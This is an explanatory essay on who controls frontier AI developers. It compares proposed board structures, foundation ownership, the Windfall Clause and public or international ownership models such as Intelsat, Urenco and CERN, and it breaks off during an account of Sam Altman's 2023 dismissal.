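The two companies differ even more in how a dangerous model can be held back. OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release itself without removing the chief executive, whereas Anthropic's trustees can only advise the company to hold a model back. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the S-1 expressly denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. If managers refuse their advice, the trustees need four directors to agree with them, the same number needed to dismiss Amodei.

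## The case for new legal forms for AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic designed the bodies meant to protect their own missions, and both have since rewritten the rules while bringing in investors. Some critics want protection that doesn't depend on the founders' goodwill. A legislature could prescribe who sits on an AI company's boards and what those boards can block, or the founders could transfer the company to an owner that may never sell it, which would bind both them and their successors.

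### A second board for technical oversight

Carter considers voluntary designs such as Anthropic's trust too weak for the pressures of AI development, and proposes adding a new class of company, the Artificial Intelligence Corporation, to Delaware law. Each such company would have a management board and a separate technical oversight board, and its AI systems would have to pass approval stages called "development gates". These duties would be statutory, so managers couldn't drop them when they became expensive.

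Carter adapts the idea from Germany, where a public company has two boards and nobody may sit on both. The management board runs the business. The supervisory board appoints the managers for up to five years, monitors them and can dismiss them for good cause. In companies with more than 2,000 employees in Germany, workers and shareholders each elect half of the supervisory board. Shareholders' representatives can insist on choosing the chair, who casts the deciding vote if a vote is tied twice, so deadlock ends in the shareholders' favour.

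A German supervisory board can also require its consent for certain transactions, such as large acquisitions. If it refuses, the managers can appeal to the shareholders, who can overrule it with three quarters of the votes cast. If an American legislature copied this rule, Elon Musk could overrule SpaceX's technical board on his own, while Mark Zuckerberg would need other shareholders' votes to do the same at Meta.

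The German model also lacks the technical expertise that Carter wants. According to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), a guide to company law in different countries, German law doesn't require companies to appoint AI specialists or set up AI committees. A German supervisory board mostly controls who the managers are, whereas a development gate would control what happens to a particular system. In that respect the technical board would resemble OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release.

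The technical board's independence would depend on who appoints its members. If shareholders elected both boards, a founder with most of the votes would pick the people who are supposed to check him. If the technical board chose its own successors, it would have the same weak claim to speak for the public as Anthropic's trustees. A government agency could appoint some members, but they might then change with each administration.

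Deadlock is less of a problem, because a gate can stay shut until the technical board agrees to open it. But the timing of the gates matters, because it is much easier for the board to stop managers from spending $2 billion on a training run than to stop them from releasing the finished product when competitors are about to release theirs.

The German two-board system has a mixed record, though Carter calls it proven. Workers held half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board when the company fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. The payments company Wirecard also had a supervisory board when it collapsed in 2020, after admitting that €1.9 billion on its books probably didn't exist. Companies with a single board have had scandals just as bad, so these cases don't show that two boards are worse. They suggest that a technical board would need direct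 access to the models, so that it didn't depend on what managers chose to tell it.

Milder reforms would keep the single board. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) discusses a mandatory board committee on security and safety for AI start-ups. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that "corporate form, on its own, will not save us" and proposes a "social business judgment standard". Judges already examine whether directors took enough care when they sold a company, and under this standard they would do the same for decisions about dangerous technology. The standard would be easier to enact than a new class of company, but judges would review decisions after they were made, whereas a development gate would operate beforehand.

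### A chamber for workers

In *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, the sociologist Ferreras (2025) proposes giving the second set of votes to a company's workers. She argues that AI developers know much more than their regulators, so a government may ban useful work because it is poorly informed, or end up serving the industry it relies on for information. She also does not think a fixed list of requirements, like seat belts in cars, can make AI safe, because developers keep revising what a system is for and how it works. She wants people who understand those choices to have power over them as the company makes them.

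Ferreras proposes a system she calls economic bicameralism, in which a company would have one chamber representing its investors and another representing its workers. The two would jointly elect the top managers, and the workers' chamber could veto the main strategic decisions. She compares today's companies to a Britain in which the House of Lords governs without a House of Commons. Workers would have considerably more power than in Germany, where they can hold half the board seats and still lose to the chair's deciding vote.

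If neither chamber can overrule the other, a deadlock leaves things as they are. Whether that is safe depends on which decisions need both chambers' approval. A deadlock blocks the release of a model if the release needs approval, but not if managers may release models freely and only a pause needs approval. A law based on Ferreras's idea would have to list the decisions that need approval and include a rule for when the chambers can't agree on a chief executive.

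Workers' shares are a bigger difficulty. Suppose an engineer owns $4 million of stock in her employer, and an early release would raise the share price by 5%. She would gain $200,000 from the release, while a saver with $100 of the same stock in her pension fund would gain $5. Members of the workers' chamber might therefore want the early release more than members of the investors' chamber do, and so fail to act as a balance to them.

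*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls such employees superstakeholders, because they have a large stake in the company's future profits but are not traditional shareholders. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, the staff threatened to leave en masse for Microsoft, as Fried and Reiter (2026) recount in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. Money was probably only part of their motive, since many also trusted Altman or thought the board had behaved badly. Whatever their motives, a workers' chamber would very likely have voted to bring him back.

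Ferreras has some evidence for her view. She cites an open letter in which AI workers said that current and former employees were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable, and that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. The signatories were willing to annoy companies in which some of them may have owned shares. But a chamber decides by majority, and they were a small minority of the industry's workers. Worried employees also tend to leave, and would then lose their vote. Fried and Reiter note that the OpenAI researchers who seemed most concerned about safety eventually left to start ventures that could compete with it.

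A legislature could reduce the conflict by letting contractors vote, including those who label data and test models, since few of them own shares. It could also link employees' votes to how much stock they have pledged to charity, as Anthropic does with its Class E shares. Both changes would make the chamber less like a body of investors, but people outside the company would still have no say, and Ferreras's comparison with Parliament suggests that they should.

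### A golden share for the public

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) suggests a way to give the public direct control. A perpetual purpose trust, which exists to serve a purpose rather than particular beneficiaries, would hold a golden share that could outvote all other shares combined. A committee would govern the trust. Its members would be either a representative sample of the public, chosen by lot, or people elected by those with a stake in the company's decisions.

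Governments sometimes hold golden shares, usually with a veto over a few named decisions. The share that Seger and colleagues describe would be much more powerful, because the public would win every dispute with the investors, so the two could not deadlock.

But the golden share could only decide matters put to a shareholder vote, and the board decides whether to release a model. To block a release, the public committee would have to replace the directors, or the company's charter would have to give the golden share a direct veto over releases. Anthropic's trustees face the same difficulty when they disagree with managers about a model.

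Drawing members by lot stops managers and investors from choosing them, but a small committee may not represent the public well. If 60% of the public opposed a release, a randomly drawn committee of 11 would have about a one in four chance of having a majority in favour. With 101 members, the chance would fall to about one in fifty. Sampling people by age, income and region can reduce the error somewhat, but a representative committee still needs to be fairly large.

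Someone must also decide which public to sample. A committee of 100 that reflected the world's population would have about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and 4 Americans. Such a committee would suit a technology with global stakes, but the United States would be very unlikely to let it control a company that supplies the American armed forces. An all-American committee would be much easier to set up, but it would leave out most of the people at risk.

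Ordinary citizens can deal with hard moral questions if they have time. In Ireland, 99 randomly selected citizens spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017 and recommended liberalising the law, and two thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. AI companies have experimented with similar methods. Seger and colleagues report that Meta ran national and international pilots and later a nearly worldwide deliberation, and that OpenAI funded experiments in deciding democratically how AI should behave. These projects did not give the public control of either company.

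Seger and colleagues also describe an oversight board that could draw on more expertise. Public officials, such as state governors, would nominate candidates, and a randomly selected group of citizens would choose among them. Two or three members might have to vote according to a public poll or a citizens' assembly. This version is probably more workable, because the members could serve long enough to learn the subject, and neither the company nor a single politician could pick them.

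### Companies that belong to foundations

Foundation-owned firms have a much longer record than any of these proposals. A founder gives a controlling stake to a foundation or trust, often for good, and nobody inherits the right to sell it. Four well-known companies show how the arrangement varies:

| Company | Who controls it | Who else owns shares | Main purposes of the foundation or trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
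| Novo Nordisk | Novo Nordisk Foundation, with about 77% of the votes and 28% of the capital | Public investors | A stable basis for the business, medical research and humanitarian causes |
| Hershey | Milton Hershey School Trust, with about 80% of the votes | Public investors | Supporting a school |
| Bosch | An industrial trust with 93% of the votes, while a charitable foundation holds about 94% of the equity without votes | The founder's descendants | Continuing the business and funding charity |
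| Zeiss | Carl Zeiss Foundation, which owns the whole parent company | Nobody | Preserving the business, looking after its workers and supporting science |

At Hershey, the chocolate maker, the trustees choose their own successors and every company director. The Novo Nordisk Foundation chooses most of the directors of its drug company, and employees elect some of the others. At Bosch, an engineering company, the people who vote on company matters are separate from the charity that receives most of the dividends, so they don't have to protect funding for grants. Zeiss, which makes optical equipment, is unusual because the science ministers of two German states administer its foundation.

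Foundations can turn a founder's values into binding rules. The physicist Ernst Abbe set up the Zeiss foundation in 1889, and its statute limited managers' pay to ten times an average worker's. Foundations can also act decisively. In 2025, after Novo Nordisk lost ground in the market for weight-loss drugs, its foundation replaced the chair and most of the other directors it had elected. But it did so for commercial reasons, much as an ordinary shareholder would have.

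The best evidence on the survival of foundation-owned firms comes from Denmark. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 of these firms with about 50,000 others between 2003 and 2012. It estimated that 30% of foundation-owned firms survive beyond 40 years, compared with 10% of the others. In any given year, the odds that a foundation-owned firm would close or disappear in a merger were about 36% lower, after adjustment for size, industry and profits. Foundation-owned firms also borrowed less, funding 52% of their assets with their own capital on average, compared with 42% for the others.

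Foundations may deserve only part of the credit for the gap in survival, because founders usually give them companies that are already established. If 33 of every 100 ordinary companies reach age 20 and 10 reach age 40, a company that a foundation receives at 20 already has a 30% chance of reaching 40, even if the foundation makes no difference. Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The foundation-owned firms were also far larger, with an average of 817 employees against 38. When the researchers compared foundation-owned firms with family firms, the difference in yearly closures was no longer statistically significant.

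Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* quotes Thomsen's bolder claim that industrial foundations live five times longer than other types of companies. The 2018 figures are better evidence, but Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues disclosed in *Corrigendum* (2019) that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped pay for the project. The funders' interest in the results doesn't make the findings wrong, but studies by other teams would be welcome.

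Foundation-owned companies seem to earn roughly normal returns. In 2004 Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that those on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed no worse than others. In 2021 Henry Hansmann and Thomsen found that Danish foundation-owned companies did better when the foundation's board kept more distance from the company's managers. Boards may simply keep more distance from companies that are already doing well, but the finding still counts against OpenAI's arrangement, in which nearly the same people have sat on the boards of the foundation and the company.

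It is less clear that these firms treat outsiders better. Copenhagen Business School (2023) summarises earlier research showing that industrial foundations tend to choose low-risk strategies and have steadier profits and share prices. But a company can be careful with its own money and still harm outsiders. In 2019 German prosecutors fined Bosch €90 million over the diesel scandal for supplying engine control units whose software helped cars cheat emissions tests.

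Thomsen and colleagues studied foundations whose most important goal is to preserve a company, and left out those for which business is secondary to charity. Survival is therefore close to being the mission of the firms they studied. A foundation that owned a frontier AI developer might have to cancel the developer's best product or even close the company, and the Danish data don't show whether it would.

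Fried and Reiter argue that Hershey and Novo Nordisk offer little reassurance about OpenAI, because both companies' missions align with their investors' interests. Hershey's trustees have a duty to keep money flowing to the school, so they would breach it if they chose directors who put other goals before profit. Novo Nordisk's foundation needs dividends for its research grants, and it fulfils its duty to give the company a stable basis largely by keeping control. OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, however, could require it to abandon a very profitable model.

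Bosch avoids that conflict in a different way, by having almost no outside investors. The clothing company Patagonia and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also have owners with a mission and no outside investors. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined investors with controllers whose mission was sharply at odds with profit from the start: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

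Their distinction is useful, but it may make the fit between the older missions and profit look more inevitable than it was. Novo Nordisk's foundation could have read its humanitarian purposes as a reason to sell insulin much more cheaply. Its mission is compatible with profit partly because it chose to pursue those purposes by giving away dividends. A frontier AI developer's foundation could make the same choice and fund excellent research while the company took reckless risks.

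The companies without investors are the more encouraging precedent for using a mission to constrain a business. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (2026) argues that a legal ban on distributing surplus money to private owners supports an organisation's mission even under financial pressure. It contrasts this with OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, whose directors owe duties to Microsoft's shareholders.

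### The Windfall Clause

Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, an AI developer would sign a binding promise to give away part of any profits so large that they amounted to a substantial fraction of the world's economic output. The clause would not change who controls the company. Companies might sign because the promise would cost them almost nothing unless they became richer than any company in history.

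Suppose the world's annual output is $100 trillion and a developer makes a profit of $3 trillion. Its clause might work like an income tax:

| Part of the profit | Share given away | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First $100 billion | 0% | Nothing |
| Next $900 billion | 1% | $9 billion |
| Remaining $2 trillion | 20% | $400 billion |
| Total: $3 trillion | About 14% | $409 billion |

A company with $120 billion in profit would pay only $200 million under the same clause. Seger and colleagues list the idea among several ways to spread AI profits more widely, alongside taxes and payments to the people whose work trains the models.

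The clause would do little to make a developer more careful. Unlike an investor who had reached OpenAI's old cap, the developer would keep 80 cents of every extra dollar, and nobody would gain the power to stop a release. The pressure to drop the promise would also be greatest just as it began to matter. OpenAI removed its cap in 2025, when very large profits had become much easier to imagine. Unless an outside beneficiary had the right to sue, the company and its investors could agree to cancel the clause.

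### Capital, relocation and delay

Frontier AI developers need huge sums, and Thomsen and colleagues note that foundation-owned firms may struggle to raise money because they don't want to dilute the foundation's control. They can avoid this dilution by selling a stake in a subsidiary instead. In 2016 the Dutch company ASML paid €1 billion for 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes optics for its chipmaking machines, but Anthropic raised about eighty times as much in one share offering.

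That offering also shows that investors will provide enormous sums without getting control. They should care about how likely the controllers are to destroy the company's value. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion wants to raise $80 billion. Normally it would have to sell 8% of its shares. If investors see a 10% chance that a public committee will halve the company's value, they will treat it as worth $950 billion, and the developer will have to sell about 8.4%, which is tolerable. If they see a 50% chance that the committee will shut the company down, the developer will have to sell 16%, and many investors will invest elsewhere.

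Fried and Reiter expect few companies to deliberately choose controllers whom investors can't remove. They also argue that one or two such companies would do society little good, because competitors would take up the profitable projects those companies abandoned. This is a strong argument against relying on voluntary legal forms, including an optional version of Carter's, but a much weaker one against a law that applies to every developer.

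Such a law gives companies a reason to incorporate elsewhere. An American company can choose which state's corporate law governs it, and Tesla moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024 after a Delaware judge struck down Musk's pay package. Delaware depends heavily on fees from companies, so it would be reluctant to impose a technical board on its most valuable ones. Germany has had a similar problem with worker representation. Some growing companies have converted to a European legal form before reaching 2,000 employees, which generally lets them keep a smaller share of worker seats on their boards.

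The remedy is to tie the requirement to what a company does instead of where it incorporates. An American business can't take deposits without a bank charter, whichever state it incorporates in. Congress could likewise forbid companies to train or sell the most capable models unless they had a technical board or a workers' chamber. A developer could then avoid the requirement only by leaving behind the country, its customers and much of its staff. Few would do that to avoid a second board, but more might try if the law gave control to a randomly selected committee.

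These designs are partly meant to cause delay, since an approval requirement that never held anything up would be useless. Delaying a better chatbot by a month does little harm, but a month's delay could be dangerous if the company needed approval to fix a flaw that criminals were already exploiting. Managers should therefore be able to withdraw a model or repair its security without approval, while new capabilities should need approval from both boards or both chambers.

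A citizens' assembly in Ireland needed several months to consider one question, and a frontier AI developer may release several models in that time. A public committee could realistically set general conditions once or twice a year, such as which dangerous abilities a model must not have. A technical board could then check each model against those conditions.

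## The case for public or international ownership

A technical board or a public committee would limit what an AI company's investors could do, but the investors would still own the company and want a return. Some people think AI, like the atomic bomb, is too dangerous for private control. They want a state or a group of states to own the companies that develop it, or at least to hold the deciding votes in them.

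A government that owned an AI developer would have a reason to consider the harm a disaster would do to its own citizens. If it owned the company with the $5 trillion project, it would gain the same $4.9 billion on average as private shareholders, but its citizens would also suffer part of the harm. If they suffered a quarter of it, their expected loss would be $12.5 billion, and the government should reject the project. If they suffered only 4%, roughly the American share of the world's population, the loss would be $2 billion, and a government that ignored foreigners would approve it. A group of states that owned the company together would take more of the harm into account, because more of the victims would be their citizens.

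### Atomic energy

In 1946 the US government owned almost the entire American atomic industry, because the army had built it during the war. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* required the president to transfer this property to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission became the exclusive owner of any plant that could produce enough fissionable material for a bomb within a reasonable time. It also owned all fissionable material in the country, no matter who had produced it.

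The president appointed the five members of the US Atomic Energy Commission with the Senate's consent and could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission could make bombs only with the president's express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year, so neither a company nor a general could decide how many to build. If the army or navy objected to one of the commission's decisions, its secretary could take the dispute to the president for a final ruling.

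The Commission hired companies and universities to run many of its plants and laboratories. These contractors had to report on their work, allow frequent inspections and ask permission before subcontracting. The University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and Union Carbide ran the enrichment plant at Oak Ridge until 1984. Contractors still operate 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. A government could likewise own AI models and data centres while the staff of OpenAI or Anthropic went on running them.

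Congress gradually ended the government's nuclear monopoly. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let companies own reactors under licence, and a 1964 law ended the government's automatic ownership of the nuclear material in them, according to a note in the U.S. Code. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, partly because critics doubted that one body could both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. The government sold its uranium enrichment business to investors in 1998, and the company went bankrupt in 2014.

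### Comsat and Intelsat

According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US Defense Department preferred private ownership of communications satellites because it expected legislation to take longer, while the State Department wanted public ownership so that it could negotiate with other governments. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work.

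The U.S. Congress compromised in the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*, which authorised a for-profit company, Comsat, with fifteen directors. The president appointed three, telephone and telegraph companies elected six, and the other shareholders elected six. No telephone company could vote for more than three candidates, which kept AT&T from filling all six of the industry's seats. No shareholder outside the industry could own more than 10% of the voting stock.

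Three directors out of fifteen can't win a vote, so the government relied more on its powers outside the boardroom. The president supervised Comsat's dealings with foreign governments. The Federal Communications Commission had to approve the satellites' technical design and any shares that Comsat issued after the first offering.

In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to own communications satellites, and Comsat managed the system for the members. A country's votes depended on how much it used the system. In 1973 the members replaced the original rules with a permanent treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971).

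| | From 1964 | From 1973 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US share of votes | 60.1% at first, never below 50.5% | At most 40% |
| Votes needed for important decisions | The US votes plus 12.5% from other members, or plus 8.5% on some matters after 60 days | Two thirds of the votes, from at least four governors, or else the support of all but three governors |
| Could the others overrule the US? | No | Yes, unless at least three other governors sided with it |

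Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5% of the votes in 1964. The Europeans could therefore delay a budget or a launch for 60 days, but after that these three countries could help the United States outvote them.

The permanent treaty banned military use of Intelsat's specialised services, such as radio navigation, but not of its ordinary telephone service. The Defense Department had wanted to use the civilian network for everything except classified messages. The armed forces also built their own satellites.

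Intelsat covered the whole world by 1969, but regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of its business. After the Cold War, the United States also had less interest in using satellite links to win over developing countries. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001. The special rules on Comsat's directors had lapsed a year earlier, according to the U.S. Code. The Luxembourg company SES bought Intelsat in 2025.

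### Urenco and CERN

In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to enrich uranium together for nuclear power stations. Their Treaty of Almelo, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1970), gave each country, or companies it nominated, the right to an equal stake. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the resulting company, Urenco, and the German utilities RWE and E.ON share the other third, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Urenco Ltd* (2026).

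The German government owns no shares but has as much power as the other governments, because each has one vote on a joint committee that decides everything unanimously. The committee must approve exports of centrifuge technology and any change to the company's founding documents, and it can give the company binding orders. A state can therefore have a veto over the most dangerous decisions without owning any of the company.

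The treaty forbids Urenco to produce weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons, and a country that withdraws remains bound by this at least until the three countries agree on a replacement. But the ban does not mention other military uses. In June 2026 the British government asked Urenco to support the production of reactor fuel "for defence purposes", as the International Panel on Fissile Materials reported in *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026). Britain's military reactors power submarines, and the treaty does not count a submarine as a nuclear weapon even when it carries nuclear weapons.

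Urenco came close to privatisation. The Dutch government announced in *Government wishes to sell shares in Urenco* (2013) that it would sell its third if it could protect non-proliferation, nuclear safety and the supply of fuel. The British government also considered selling, but both governments still own their shares.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, belongs to an organisation of states. Each member has one vote on its council, although richer members pay more, and most decisions need a simple majority. Its founding convention, in the UK Treaty Series (1960), rules out work for military requirements and requires CERN to make its results generally available. The organisation has grown from 12 members to 25 and has never privatised the laboratory. The members did not expect to sell its discoveries, so they could accept open publication and equal votes.

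### A golden share in US Steel and a stake in Intel

When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the American government insisted on receiving a golden share. It pays no dividend, but it lets the president appoint one director. The company also needs the president's consent to:

- change its name, or move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or its legal home from the United States
- move production or jobs abroad
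- reduce or delay the roughly $11 billion that Nippon promised to invest
- buy a significant competing business in the United States
- close or idle plants during agreed periods, apart from ordinary temporary stoppages

Donald Trump holds the powers attached to the golden share in US Steel while he is president, and they then pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments. In September 2025 US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois. According to press reports, the commerce secretary had warned the company's chief executive that Trump would use the golden share.

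None of these rights concerns safety, but the method could suit AI. A similar share could require a developer to get the government's consent before releasing a model with certain capabilities or sending its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) abroad. The share would cost the government far less than buying the company. But a president could also use it to help an ally or win votes in a particular state.

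The US government got a large stake in Intel but almost no control. In August 2025 it agreed to pay $8.9 billion, mostly from unpaid grants under a 2022 law, for 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company. The government has no board seat or special information rights, and with limited exceptions it must vote as Intel's board recommends. It can buy another 5% at $20 a share within five years, but only if Intel's stake in its contract chipmaking business falls below 51%.

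A similar stake in an AI developer would give the government the same conflict of interest that the OpenAI Foundation has, because the government would lose money on any safety rule that reduced the company's value.

### Proposals for AI

The philosopher William MacAskill sets out the most detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls it "Intelsat for AGI" and only tentatively considers it feasible and desirable. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more existing companies to develop the models.

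The United States would have 52% of the votes and could settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing the values it should follow, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The eight other founders would share 15% of the equity, so all nine together would barely reach two thirds of the votes. The United States could therefore block any major decision, but it would need considerable support from other members to pass one.

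A possible flaw in the plan is that it ties votes to equity but gives companies no votes on the equity they buy. If companies bought all 23% that the plan sets aside for later investors, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 percentage points that carry votes, or just over two thirds. It would then need only the agreement of five other founders, unless the treaty fixed its vote at 52%.

Voting rules would not stop the United States from seizing the data centres on its territory. MacAskill would therefore put half of the data centres in other member countries and give the leaders of every founding country a switch to shut them down. The founding countries would also each hold part of the encrypted weights, and six would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. MacAskill acknowledges that the encryption may not be technically feasible.

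A "CERN for AI" can mean several things. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposed a publicly funded European institution that would build trustworthy general-purpose AI and cost tens of billions of euros. The European Commission used the same phrase that year for a plan to build large data centres in partnership with companies. Shared data centres would help researchers who can't afford their own, but they wouldn't change who controls OpenAI or Google.

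MAGIC, the Multinational AGI Consortium that Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, is much stricter. It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else and share the benefits among themselves. Unlike CERN, it would be closed and highly secure. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis deliberately leave aside whether states would agree to the moratorium.

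Others want one government in charge. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. That year former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take over the most important AI work by 2027 or 2028, perhaps through close contracts with companies instead of outright nationalisation.

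Official policy has been more modest. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, uses the national laboratories' data and computers to apply AI to science. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to take part but kept ownership of their models.

### Concentrated power and secrecy

Governments already control armies, police forces and intelligence agencies. A government that also owned the only frontier AI developer would depend less on the soldiers and officials who can now refuse illegal orders. MacAskill lists concentration and abuse of power among the disadvantages of an international project compared with regulated private companies. He thinks a coalition is safer than a single country because each member would fear domination by the others.

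Congress tried to limit the danger in the 1946 Act by making commissioners hard to dismiss. Members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the old Commission's licensing work, have the same protection in law, but in June 2025 Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause. The head of a public AI project might have no better protection.

Supporters of public ownership reply that private companies can concentrate power too. Musk has 82% of the votes at SpaceX, and four founders can direct a majority of Anthropic's general votes. Citizens can't vote these people out, and the constitutional limits on government don't apply to them.

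The reply is a good answer to the claim that private ownership automatically spreads power, but a state can still tax, regulate or prosecute a private company, and rival developers can expose one another's failures. A public monopoly would remove the rivals and leave the state to police itself. If one private company pulled so far ahead that neither its rivals nor the state could restrain it, a public owner that answered to voters and courts would look safer.

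Public ownership would also have little benefit if AGI changed less than its supporters expect. One possibility described in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) is that progress meets bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up and governments cope. A monopoly would then create a political danger to solve a problem that ordinary competition and regulation could handle.

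Secrecy makes a public owner harder to supervise. Under the 1946 Act, almost all information about atomic weapons, fissionable material and nuclear power was secret unless the Commission decided otherwise. Anyone who passed it on with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. In December 1949 the government's plutonium works at Hanford deliberately released a large amount of radioactive iodine in a military experiment. People living downwind did not learn of it until 1986. This is strong evidence that a state, like a company, will put outsiders at risk when it expects nobody to find out.

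Yet a public AI project would need some secrecy, because a thief who copied the weights could run the model without its safeguards. International ownership doesn't guarantee security. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the internationally owned company Urenco and took centrifuge designs home, where they helped Pakistan build its bomb. He later sold the technology to other countries. Bannink, of the Dutch nuclear research centre Laka, covers Khan's network in a history of Urenco.

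### Rivalry, pace and competence

Governments considered international ownership of atomic energy in 1946. Under the American Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or managed every dangerous nuclear activity in the world. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first, and the plan failed. Congress had prepared for an agreement by providing in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 that any later treaty would override the Act where the two conflicted.

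An AI project that left out China could provoke a similar race. MacAskill would invite China to join later and offer equity and cheap access to the project's AI to countries that stopped training frontier models. China might still see a project with an American majority as a threat. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* that an American Manhattan Project for AI could lead rivals to sabotage it.

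Private developers are already racing each other, so public ownership would not necessarily make the race worse. If all the leading countries joined one project, it could end the race. But if each country nationalised its own developers, those developers would compete for military advantage instead of customers.

Negotiating an international project would also take time. Intelsat's members signed their first agreement two years after Congress created Comsat, which was fast for a treaty but would be slow for AI. They moved that quickly by limiting the talks to a few allies and postponing the hardest questions. The Europeans accepted weak terms in 1964 partly because everyone expected the American lead to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's position in later talks. Forethought's history of Intelsat acknowledges that an American lead in AI might grow instead, which would give the United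 States less reason to give up votes later.

Slowness might be justified if it made the project more careful. MacAskill expects that a project far ahead of its competitors could pause for months at dangerous moments. But he would get that lead by funding training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, and he accepts that this would speed up AI development. Speeding it up in this way makes sense only if the project then pauses.

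A government could hire contractors for the expertise it lacks, but it would still need enough experts of its own to check their work. In 1989 federal agents raided Rocky Flats, a government-owned plant in Colorado that made plutonium parts for bombs. Rockwell, the contractor that ran the plant, later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. At a public AI laboratory, the contractor's researchers would probably understand the models much better than the officials inspecting them.

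### What AI lacks

The US government didn't have to buy the atomic industry in 1946, but taking over AI companies today would require compensation under the Constitution. Anthropic alone was worth about $1.4 trillion at its offering price. The $81 billion it raised in its share offering would fund CERN, which spends around 1.3 billion Swiss francs a year, for roughly fifty years.

Inspectors can check whether an enrichment plant serves civilian or military purposes because most power stations use uranium that is 3% to 5% uranium-235, while bombs usually need about 90%. The three governments behind Urenco could therefore share a civilian business and ban the military product. AI has no comparable dividing line, because a model that helps a bank find flaws in its own software can also help an army find flaws in an enemy's.

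Satellites were also easier to control than AI, because in the 1960s the US government was the only Western supplier of rockets that could launch them. A company that wanted to compete with Intelsat therefore needed the government's help. AI weights fit on ordinary storage devices, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can use them.

The closest equivalent in AI is the supply of advanced chips. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of them, and their production depends on TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. That gives America's allies more bargaining power than they had over satellites. But governments can restrict chip sales without owning an AI company.

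## Can a mission body hold out against investors, staff and founders?

No government has bought a frontier AI developer, so for now mission bodies are the main check on managers inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers disagree about how these bodies are likely to fail.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* predicts that mission bodies will do too little. OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from shareholders but paid staff and suppliers partly in shares, so the people the companies most need to keep also want profit. Fried and Reiter accept that this may happen, but argue that mission bodies may also do too much. Investors can't replace a mission body's members, and nobody knows how to reward those members for benefiting humanity, so they might take drastic action that hurts investors and sets back their own cause, an outcome Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

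The remedies conflict, because a weak mission body needs more power, but somebody must be able to remove a reckless one. Both sides draw much of their evidence from less than a week of events at OpenAI.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board still had full legal control of the company. Three directors had left earlier that year, leaving six, so four votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, voted to dismiss him.

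| November 2023 | The board | Staff, investors and Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friday 17 | Dismissed Altman on a video call at noon and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive | The board's chair, Greg Brockman, resigned from the company in protest. Microsoft, which had only minutes' notice, publicly backed OpenAI and Murati |
| Saturday 18 | Came under pressure to reverse its decision | Microsoft, the investment firm Thrive Capital and OpenAI's senior managers pushed for Altman's return |
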